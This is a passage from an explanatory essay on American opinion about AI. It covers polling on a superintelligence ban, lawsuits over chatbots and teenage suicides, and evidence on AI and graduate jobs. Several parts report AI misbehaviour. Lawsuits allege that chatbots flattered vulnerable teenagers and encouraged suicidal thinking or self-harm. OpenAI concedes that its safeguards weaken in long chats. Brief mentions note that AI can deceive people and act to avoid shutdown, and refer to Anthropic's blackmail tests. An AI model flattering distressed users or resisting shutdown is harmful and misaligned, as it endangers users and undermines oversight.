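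Max Tegmark, the institute's president, claimed that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible. If so, his 95% includes the ambiguous group, the people who weren't sure and about 11% who were happy with normal business processes. The 64% is a much better measure of opposition.

The survey's wording probably contributed to that figure, though it covered both sides. Before giving their views, respondents read that superhuman AI could "outmaneuver human organizations" and might follow expert-level AI "within months or even weeks". They also read that it could make scientific discoveries beyond human reach and that its proponents expected "enormous benefits". They then rated reasons for and against developing it, apparently before choosing how development should proceed. About 67% thought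 that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 66% thought that possible extinction was a good reason not to. Little of this was unfair, but people who had never thought about superintelligence would have answered the main question minutes after being asked about human extinction.

Some of the questions were also confusing or leading. About 23% of respondents called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. A few may have thought extinction unlikely, but others probably lost track of the double negative or chose "bad" because extinction is bad. Another question was about the chance of significant harm to humanity if companies develop advanced AI "without proper safeguards", a condition that strongly suggests the answer.

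Respondents could also support several policies at once. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) emphasises that 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development and 64% wanted an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. About 73% also wanted rules like those for medicines. But Bryson Gillette found that rules like those for software were more popular than the pause, so at least a third of adults must have supported regulating AI both like medicines and like software. Because those regimes are very different, many of these people probably wanted some kind of regulation without having settled on which.

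The institute also argues that people who know more about AI are more cautious. Among the highest scorers on a quiz about what AI can already do, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of the lowest scorers. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down, so the quiz partly measured whether they had heard the alarming news. When people rated their own knowledge instead, opponents were more likely than average to say they had little or none.

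### The objections

Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI earlier that year, called the statement counterproductive and silly. He objected that signatories could agree on it only because it left out the unpleasant details. A ban in one country would not stop the others, so a real prohibition would need worldwide enforcement. Ball feared a global body with essentially unchecked power more than the alternative. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed with him and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, which is inaccurate because ordinary AI development could continue.

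The statement indeed names no enforcement body. Scott Alexander answered that people often have to establish that they care about a problem before anyone works out a plan. Tegmark gave the example of child labor, which campaigners rightly wanted to ban before they had defined "child" or "labor". Ball replied that restrictions on child labor were far easier to implement. He has the better argument here, because an inspector can see a child in a factory, whereas a developer may not know how capable a model will be until after training. But it's an argument for working out the details, which MIRI had already tried to do in its draft treaty.

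The definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply even before enforcement began. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence", for example, would be legal if it turned out to be only a good assistant. A regulator would have to decide in advance which systems might come to outperform everyone at nearly everything, and companies would have a strong incentive to say that theirs would not.

Ball worried most about the promise to lift the ban once superintelligence was safe. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build it, but he couldn't see how existing research could continue under this one. If scientists need to experiment on very advanced systems to learn how to control them, a strict ban could prevent the research needed to lift it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who signed the statement, was surprised by this objection because he had assumed the condition was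 a concession to people like Ball.

Others doubt that anyone could ever meet the conditions. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, concludes that the prohibition is in effect permanent. A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met such a test. Most new technologies faced no such test in advance, so their history doesn't show whether the conditions can be met, and "broad" consensus doesn't have to mean unanimity. Mowshowitz doesn't think anyone could prove a superintelligence safe, but would accept reducing the risk to a tolerable level. But the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus, or whether a poll, a referendum or an act of Congress would count as public buy-in, so opponents of superintelligence could always ask for more.

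One objection is that an American ban would hand China the lead. Tristan Harris, a technology critic who signed the statement, replied that neither country "wins" by building something it can't control. He also said that President Xi had personally asked for an agreement with Biden to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. That is encouraging, but such a promise requires both countries to give up little, whereas a ban on superintelligence would require each to give up what it might see as a decisive advantage and to trust that the other had done the same.

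Ball and Tegmark later debated the question in person. Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a recording of the debate, also covers regulation and legal liability as alternatives to a ban. Ball prefers practical, incremental measures like these. Mowshowitz also supports them but doubts they would be enough on their own.

### Slow it down, but don't stop

Most Americans wanted slower AI development long before the statement. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in 2023 that 72% of voters preferred to slow it down and 8% to speed it up, in a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% of adults in February 2026 thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. The poll questions differ too much to show whether the desire to slow AI had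 changed.

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The 64% in the institute's poll matches this figure only by coincidence, because AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI in general.

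People can think AI is moving too fast for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In the October 2026 Ipsos poll for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH. A third of the country is a large share, but it is only about half the share who want AI to slow down.

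CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September, in which most wanted slower AI development and very few wanted to stop AI completely. This is compatible with the statement, whose signatories don't ask anyone to stop ordinary AI. Most Americans also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is a harder result for the signatories.

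How much that rivalry matters to people depends on what pollsters compare it with. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, from December 2025, reported that eight in ten voters chose careful development to manage the risks, while two in ten chose rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China. These voters would probably welcome a slowdown that didn't put the country behind, but nobody had asked them whether they would rather lose the country's lead or lose control of AI.

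The institute has good evidence that the public has not agreed to superintelligence, since only 16% of respondents in its own poll were content with development under current conditions. Its evidence that Americans want a prohibition is weaker, because it comes mainly from that one poll. A better test would ask some respondents about a ban that China had also accepted, and others about a ban that China had not accepted.

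## Chatbots, teenage suicides and child safety

Megan Garcia sued the makers of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, a year before the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations on the app. The parents of another teenager sued OpenAI in August 2025, and more families sued after them. By the end of that year, a Senate panel had heard from grieving parents, and California had a law on AI companions, which are chatbots designed or used for friendship, romance or emotional support.

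Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from lawsuits. A complaint is the plaintiff's account, and its claims remain allegations until the defendant admits them or a court finds them true.

### The Setzer case

Garcia sued Character Technologies, which ran the app, along with its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. They had left Google to start the company, and Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal. According to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*, Garcia filed the suit on 23 October 2024 and claimed that the company knew its design was dangerous.

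In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised Garcia's account of her son Sewell's use of the company's app. Sewell downloaded it in April 2023, when it was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the exchanges were romantic or sexual. Garcia alleges that he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, quit the junior varsity basketball team and wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters. A therapist who didn't know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and exchanged messages with the character shortly before his death.

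The companies asked Conway to dismiss the case, but in May 2025 Conway let nearly all of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway did not decide whether Garcia's allegations were true, because at that stage a judge assumes they are and considers only whether they would amount to a legal wrong.

The companies mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit, because users have a right to receive what the characters write. Conway accepted that Character Technologies could defend its users' rights, as an earlier court had let a beer seller defend the rights of young men legally barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She reasoned that speech expresses something, and that the companies had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech.

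They also argued that the app was a service, not a product. Florida law makes companies strictly liable for defective products, but courts generally don't treat ideas or words as products. If they did, a publisher might be liable for what someone did after reading a novel. Conway separated the app's design from the ideas in the conversations. She allowed Garcia to sue over the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems and the characters' human mannerisms, which included stuttering and typing "Uhm". This distinction will be hard to apply, because an "Uhm" is both a design choice and part of what the character wrote.

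Google had argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. Conway kept Google in the case partly because its employees had researched the dangers of the model that Garcia claims Character.AI was built on. They had worried that users would read too much meaning into a chatbot's text, and Google had refused to release the model in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google's caution thus became evidence that it knew of the risk, much as Anthropic's blackmail tests brought that company alarming headlines the same month.

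The free-speech group FIRE, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, objected that Conway had made "only a cursory analysis" of an argument that had defeated similar claims against other media for decades. The objection is serious because a company that can face trial over any harmful sentence has a reason to block much harmless conversation too. But developers can design a chatbot to respond differently when a user mentions suicide, whereas a film is the same for every viewer. The law blogger Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, correctly predicted that the ruling would encourage more lawsuits, though he thought it might also give plaintiffs false hope.

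### August to November 2025

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots had allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages. The report was damaging because Meta's staff had written down what they considered acceptable. Unlike in the Setzer case, nobody had to work out whether a model had malfunctioned or whether a conversation had caused a death.

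Twelve days later, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. The seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) include wrongful death, negligence, defective design and failure to warn. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thinking and helped him plan his death.

In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered seven companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they assess and limit the chatbots' effects on children, but did not accuse them of wrongdoing. Garcia and Matthew Raine testified at a Senate hearing on 16 September, the day *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* went on sale. In her written testimony, Garcia (2025) criticised features including a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile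 of our kids".

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in California in November. Four of them concerned deaths, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, and three of the four people who died were adults. The lawsuits involved adults as well as children, although news coverage often presents chatbots and suicide as a story about children.

### From homework to dependence

The families describe a gradual change in how people used the chatbots. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents' central claim, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, is that its flattery made him psychologically dependent on it. They say in the complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, that it became his "confidant and therapist".

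Chatbots can learn to flatter because developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. Flattery does little harm when a teenager shares his poetry. But if he writes that his life is worthless, a chatbot that has learned to agree may confirm what he already believes, whereas a friend might argue with him or call his mother. Remembering earlier conversations makes a chatbot more useful, but it can also strengthen this effect by making the chatbot seem more like someone who knows him.

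OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards work less reliably in long conversations than in short ones. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a post it published on the day the Raines sued, explains that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that its developers had trained it not to give. This admission is the best evidence that the safeguards weaken as alleged, since OpenAI had no interest in inventing a flaw in its own product, but it doesn't establish that the flaw contributed to Adam's death.

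The families also allege that the chatbots drew users away from other people. Someone who confides in a chatbot may feel less need to confide in anyone else, so the people who could help know less about how they are doing. Setzer's therapist, for example, did not know about the app. Isolation could also lead people to chatbots, because those who are already lonely or depressed have more reason to seek a companion that is always available.

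The Raines' lawyers argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because it already blocks requests for copyrighted material. The comparison is only partly fair, since a request for song lyrics is usually obvious from a single message, while signs of a crisis may be scattered over weeks of ordinary chat. In May 2026 OpenAI described recognising such risks as "a difficult, long-term challenge" and reported on safety summaries intended to help ChatGPT respond to them. But the Raines allege that OpenAI's systems had extensively documented the themes of Adam's conversations. If so, the main problem was that the company didn't act on a danger it could already see.

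Lawyers for several plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT's design maximises engagement. OpenAI denies trying to hold people's attention and says it cares more about being helpful. Internal documents about how the company measured success would help settle this, and a trial could make them public.

### OpenAI's defence

In a November 2025 court filing responding to the Raines, OpenAI argued that a full reading of the chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death (Claims Journal, 2025). According to the filing, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had suffered from suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people had ignored his cries for help.

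Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, since its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

The argument about terms of use is weak, whatever its legal merits, because OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond to people who mention suicide and so clearly expected some users to mention it. The 100 referrals are stronger evidence because they show that the safeguards often worked, though not that they always did. In OpenAI's own example of a failure in a long conversation, ChatGPT starts by correctly pointing to a hotline.

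Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to know what would have happened without ChatGPT. But the Raines' wrongful death claim doesn't require proof that ChatGPT was the only cause, and people with a history of such thoughts need the safeguards most. The defence also won't apply to every case. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes a later suit over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who, according to the complaint, had no history of mental health problems.

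OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted selectively from the chats. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, then reported in December that the family wanted to keep only some of them secret. It is hard for outsiders to judge what caused the death from a few excerpts chosen by one side or the other.

### More than a million people a week

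OpenAI made the scale of the issue public in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied the percentage to roughly 800 million weekly users:

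0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people

The same post contained estimates for two other kinds of distress. OpenAI also compared an updated model with its predecessor on more than 1,000 difficult test conversations of each kind.

| Signs in a conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Test responses that met OpenAI's standard, before and after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
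| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% |

Adding up the people in the table would count some of them more than once, because one user can show several signs. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change the figures a lot, and that its detection system produces false positives.

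To see why, suppose that 800,000 users, or 0.1%, really express such intent in a week, and that the system detects 90% of them, or 720,000 people. Suppose it also wrongly flags just 0.06% of everyone else. That adds about 480,000 people, for a total of 1.2 million. The system would be wrong about only one ordinary user in 1,700, yet 40% of the people it flagged would be mistakes. It would also miss 80,000 people. (These error rates are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.)

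Even an exact count of the people who mention suicide to ChatGPT would not show whether ChatGPT made them suicidal. About one American adult in twenty seriously considers suicide in a given year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are in distress, whether it helps them, harms them or makes no difference. The figure of 1.2 million does show that the quality of ChatGPT's responses matters a great deal, because even a rare failure can affect many people.

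OpenAI claimed that the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses about suicide and self-harm by 65%, but it didn't publish how common they had been. If they had occurred in 1% of these users' conversations, about 12,000 people would have received one each week before the update and 4,200 after it. If the rate had been 10%, about 42,000 people would still have received one each week after the update. The company also set the standard for a satisfactory response. It consulted more than 170 clinicians, who agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable 71–77% of the time.

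### What research shows about teenagers

Nearly a third of American teenagers used chatbots daily, according to a December 2025 Pew study cited in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health* (Duffy, 2026). Much of this use is for homework. But in a survey that the nonprofit Common Sense Media published in July 2025, 72% of teenagers had tried an AI companion and about half used one at least a few times a month.

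If chatbots had no effect on suicide, and daily use were as common among teenagers who die by suicide as among others, nearly 300 of every 1,000 who died would still have been daily users. Their parents would find long chat histories on their phones, and some of those chats would be about despair. A suicide involving a chatbot is therefore not enough to show that chatbots raise the number of deaths. Even without statistics showing such an increase, a court can examine what a chatbot wrote to assess whether it contributed to a particular death.

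On the day the Raines sued, the journal *Psychiatric Services* published a study by the research organisation RAND of how ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude respond to questions about suicide. The chatbots generally refused to answer the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on less extreme ones, and the study concluded that all three needed "further refinement" (Fortune, 2025). "We need some guardrails," said the lead author, Ryan McBain. The study tested isolated questions, so it doesn't show how chatbots respond in long, intimate conversations like those at the centre of the lawsuits.

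The evidence on whether AI companionship relieves loneliness is mixed. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly 1,000 adults for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants largely chose how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to the heavier use. The two findings are also compatible, because a conversation can comfort someone in the moment even if regular use leaves them with fewer friends over time.

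Both studies are about adults, so neither can show how a companion chatbot affects a 14-year-old over ten months, and researchers can't ethically assign suicidal teenagers to a chatbot that might fail them. The case for protecting minors therefore rests mostly on the chatbots' known flaws, a few terrible cases and the ordinary view that companies should show a product is safe for children before offering it to them. I think this justifies age checks and tests of long conversations, but not the conclusion that chatbots have made teenagers in general more suicidal.

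### What the companies and lawmakers did

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued. Parents can limit how their teenagers use ChatGPT and receive an alert if the system detects that a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described plans to let adults choose a trusted contact whom OpenAI could notify.

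The controls help only families who know that their child is using a chatbot. Garcia alleges that she and her husband did not know what kind of app their son was using. A teenager can also open an account with a false age or use another company's chatbot. Limiting what ChatGPT may discuss also has a drawback, since a teenager who will not talk to an adult might have followed its advice to call a hotline.

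Character.AI went further in the autumn of 2025, when it announced that users under 18 could no longer have open-ended conversations with its characters. This was an expensive decision for a company popular with teenagers, and a better sign than any statement of sympathy of how seriously it took the pressure. The restriction still depends on reliable age checks, and their absence was one of Garcia's complaints.

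In October 2025, California Governor Newsom signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect in January 2026. Companies must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and must disclose that a chatbot is not human where a reasonable person might be misled. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, because he thought it might completely ban children from using such tools.

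Seven states introduced bills on chatbots in their 2025 sessions, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, which attributes them to high-profile cases such as those against Character.AI. The center was involved in that litigation, so it has an interest in crediting it. The Setzer case could have prompted the bills introduced in the spring, but the Raine case could not, because the Raines had not yet sued. In Congress, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in October 2025 to bar companies from offering AI companions to minors.

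### Where the cases stand

In January 2026, Garcia and four other families agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. Duffy reported that the terms were not public. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it also means no appeals court will use Garcia's case to decide whether a chatbot's output is speech.

Character.AI announced in October 2026 that it had entered bankruptcy and was seeking a buyer. It blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds", but it had also struggled to make money. In 2023 it was valued at more than $1 billion despite having no revenue, according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Its founders spoke that year of powering "personalized superintelligence", two years before Zuckerberg promised something similar. The lawsuits may have hastened the company's failure,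 but there is no good way to separate their effect from that of a weak business.

Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.ai. Newly public parts of the complaint describe conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to starve or hurt themselves. When Oberoi (2026) tested the chatbots for *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, he couldn't reproduce this behaviour. The company had added safeguards by then, so his test doesn't show how the characters behaved in 2025.

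The litigation against OpenAI is still growing. In early 2026, a California court combined a number of the cases into one coordinated proceeding. On 14 October 2026, eight states, all of which voted for Trump in 2024, filed their own suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) noticed in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that these suits share long identical passages, and that many of the accusations resemble the states' claims against Meta over teenagers and social media, which Meta settled in August. On 16 October, Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents several plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, and in the other two the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis.

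By December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) in the San Francisco Focal, a small local outlet. Plaintiffs elsewhere have blamed ChatGPT for violence against others. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, for example, alleges that it failed to recognise the gunman as a threat. The rise in lawsuits is good evidence that lawyers think they can win or settle them, but it does little to show that chatbots are becoming more dangerous, especially since ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026 and publicity encourages families to look through old chats.

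### Why these stories moved so fast

The Senate hearing took place only three weeks after the Raines filed their lawsuit, while the signatories of the 2023 pause letter never got their pause. One obvious reason is that the harm had happened to an identifiable person. A senator who doubts that superintelligence is possible can still listen to a father describe his son, and nobody wants to argue the other side. The evidence was also easy to understand, because a parent can read a chat transcript without knowing how a model works.

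The families could also sue under existing product liability and negligence law, without waiting for Congress to pass laws on AI. Courts had to respond to these lawsuits even if politicians ignored them. Lawyers already had experience from suing over social media. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented Garcia, had brought such cases before it sued over chatbots. Many parents also already believed that technology companies had put profit ahead of their children.

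Lawmakers could also take small steps, such as requiring chatbots to remind users to take breaks. These reminders are easy to add and don't require a treaty with China, whereas a ban on superintelligence might. Parents who heard about the risks of chatbots could ask their children that same evening which apps they used. Someone who has just learned that AI might cause human extinction has no comparable first step.

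This speed is better evidence of attention and political response than of a change in public attitudes. Google searches for "AI regulation" rose in late August 2025, around the time of the Raine case. Child-safety groups later became important opponents of federal preemption, a national rule that would stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The deaths may also have contributed to the rise in "very negative" answers that YouGov found between August 2025 and January 2026, but nobody has isolated their effect or that of the book on extinction.

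## Fear of job losses among young graduates

On 28 May 2025, six days after Anthropic's blackmail tests became public, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10% and 20%. Job loss is an everyday harm, like the harms to teenagers, but far more families can imagine it happening to them.

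### The warnings of May 2025

Amodei said he was speaking out because few people knew what was coming. He had spent that day on stage promoting how well his company's new model could write code. A claim that AI can replace half the junior staff in an office is also a sales pitch to employers, and Amodei acknowledged that critics accused him of hype. But he also suggested taxing AI companies perhaps 3% of their revenue from each use of a model, which would cost Anthropic a lot.

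He feared for democracy as well as jobs. He argued that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because the economy needs their work, and that without this leverage "things become kind of scary". This comes close to a catastrophic risk, though the headline was about a "white-collar bloodbath".

Other executives had made similar claims. Zuckerberg predicted in January that Meta and its rivals would probably have AI that could code like a mid-level engineer that year, and Meta soon announced plans to shrink its workforce by 5%. Aneesh Raman, an executive at LinkedIn, wrote in *The New York Times* in May that AI was breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder". Axios also listed layoffs at Microsoft (6,000 people), Walmart (1,500) and the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (500), but it quoted only CrowdStrike as citing AI as one of its reasons. Even that statement is weak evidence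 that AI caused the layoffs, since a company that wants to cut costs may prefer to present layoffs as a response to a technological turning point.

Executives who believed the forecast could also stop hiring juniors before AI was able to do the work. Axios disclosed that its managers had to explain why AI wouldn't be doing a job before getting approval to fill it. Two days after the interview, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) noted that some companies that had bet on AI were already backtracking.

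The forecast came out just as the job market for graduates looked unusually bad. On 29 May, Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025) covered a report on graduate unemployment by the consultancy Oxford Economics. The firm's economist called it "some of the first evidence" that AI was eliminating entry-level office jobs. According to Marketplace's *The tough job market for new college grads* (2025), almost 6% of degree-holders aged 22 to 27 were unemployed, against about 4% of all workers. In three decades of records, unemployment had very rarely been higher among young graduates than in the workforce as a whole.

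There were older explanations for this. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, told Marketplace that graduates' advantage in finding work had been shrinking since the mid-2010s, partly because there were more of them. He also compared hiring a graduate to a capital investment, which businesses postpone when they are unsure about the economy. Only about 6% of firms had adopted AI by then, according to Goldman Sachs. An effect from AI was more plausible at big technology companies, since they hired 25% fewer new graduates than in 2023.

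### Canaries in the payroll data

The best-known evidence that AI was already hurting young workers comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen released in August 2025 and updated in 2026. It uses records from ADP, which runs the payroll for firms that employ over 26 million Americans. The updated version includes only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which leaves between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

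They then sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI, an estimate of how much of a job's work a language model could do or speed up. Their main measure came from other researchers, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks in each occupation. Software development and customer service score high, though an employer in a high-scoring field may not use AI at all.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. So for every 100 young people who had worked in exposed jobs there were now 89, whereas there would have been 110 if those jobs had kept pace:

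1 − 89 ÷ 110 ≈ 19%

This 19% is a shortfall relative to a comparison group, not the share of young people's jobs that disappeared. Total employment in the age group fell by only about 2%. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%, which suggests that whatever happened in these occupations mostly didn't harm experienced workers.

By a simple count, the gap has widened by four points since July 2025, when it was 15%. Comparing the latest figure with the original headline figure of 13% would overstate the growth, because the 13% came from comparing workers within the same firm. If a bank cut hiring in every department because interest rates had risen, a simple count would include the loss of young analysts, while the within-firm estimate would first subtract the change in the bank's whole workforce. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread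 Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, report that the within-firm estimates still point in the same direction, but concede that they have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up.

The gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, not because those workers left or lost their jobs more often than before. The cause is hard to see from the outside, since a rejected applicant can't tell whether the employer used AI instead, froze hiring or chose another graduate. Irene Chang, a 21-year-old engineering graduate, told KERA News' *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that she had sent about 450 applications and had 19 interviews without an offer. She suspects that AI is part of the reason, and 47% of recent graduates in a ZipRecruiter survey said it had already affected hiring in their field.

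Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used a measure more directly tied to AI, based on Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. Anthropic classifies each use by whether Claude does the task for the person or helps the person do it. Among the youngest workers, employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly does the task, and there was no similar pattern where it mostly helps. The association between automation and falling employment weakened steadily with age.

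Their explanation is that AI is good at codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, and worse at tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. A chatbot can provide what a new paralegal has learned about motions from textbooks, but not what paralegals later learn on the job, such as which judge dislikes long motions.

### Remote work and other suspects

Occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, any of which could hurt young workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these differences by comparing employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, controlling for one difference at a time. The ranges below are calculated from their published standard errors.

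| What they allowed for | How far growth in the most exposed fifth lagged, ages 22–25 | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 points | 11 to 25 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points | 10 to 26 |
| Working from home | 15 points | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 points | −3 to 19 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the uncertainty range then includes zero. If employers wanted fewer young graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, employment in the exposed occupations would have weakened anyway, because they employ so many graduates. But the adjustment may also remove some of AI's real effect, since much of what people learn at college is the codified knowledge that AI can supposedly replace. The data can't show which explanation is right.

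In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) blame working from home. Junior employees take up some of their senior colleagues' time, which firms accept because juniors learn and become more valuable. If everyone works from home, supervising juniors takes longer and they learn less by watching colleagues, so hiring someone experienced becomes more attractive.

Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they compared occupations on each factor separately, two standard deviations more exposure to AI or to remote work predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they included both factors in the same calculation, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank sharply, and they often couldn't distinguish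 it from zero.

Exposure to AI and suitability for remote work are hard to separate because most jobs that people can do at home are also jobs that AI can help with. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.77, where 1 would mean that they put occupations in the same order. Software developers are near the top of both and electricians are near the bottom. Any estimate of their separate effects therefore relies heavily on the occupations that rank high on only one.

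The early timing fits remote work better than AI. The newsletter Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The Daily Upside reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributed 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. But remote work is a weaker explanation for the gap in the payroll data, which was still widening in mid-2026 and is concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. In that data, accounting for remote work removes only about three of the 18 points. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, and they say their results don't rule out large effects of AI on the labor market.

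Remote work and AI could also both have contributed to the decline, one after the other. Forked Lightning argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate, documented tasks that are easy to automate. If so, the decline can't easily be attributed to just one of them.

Government records partly support both sides. In *You're (not) Hired*, a study for the US Census Bureau, Tucker finds less hiring of early-career workers in AI-exposed industries across most sectors, with an immediate change after ChatGPT's release. But there are signs of earlier shifts around the start of the pandemic. The gap is larger in the payroll data than in national surveys, so 19% is probably too high for the country as a whole.

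### Why graduate unemployment didn't spike

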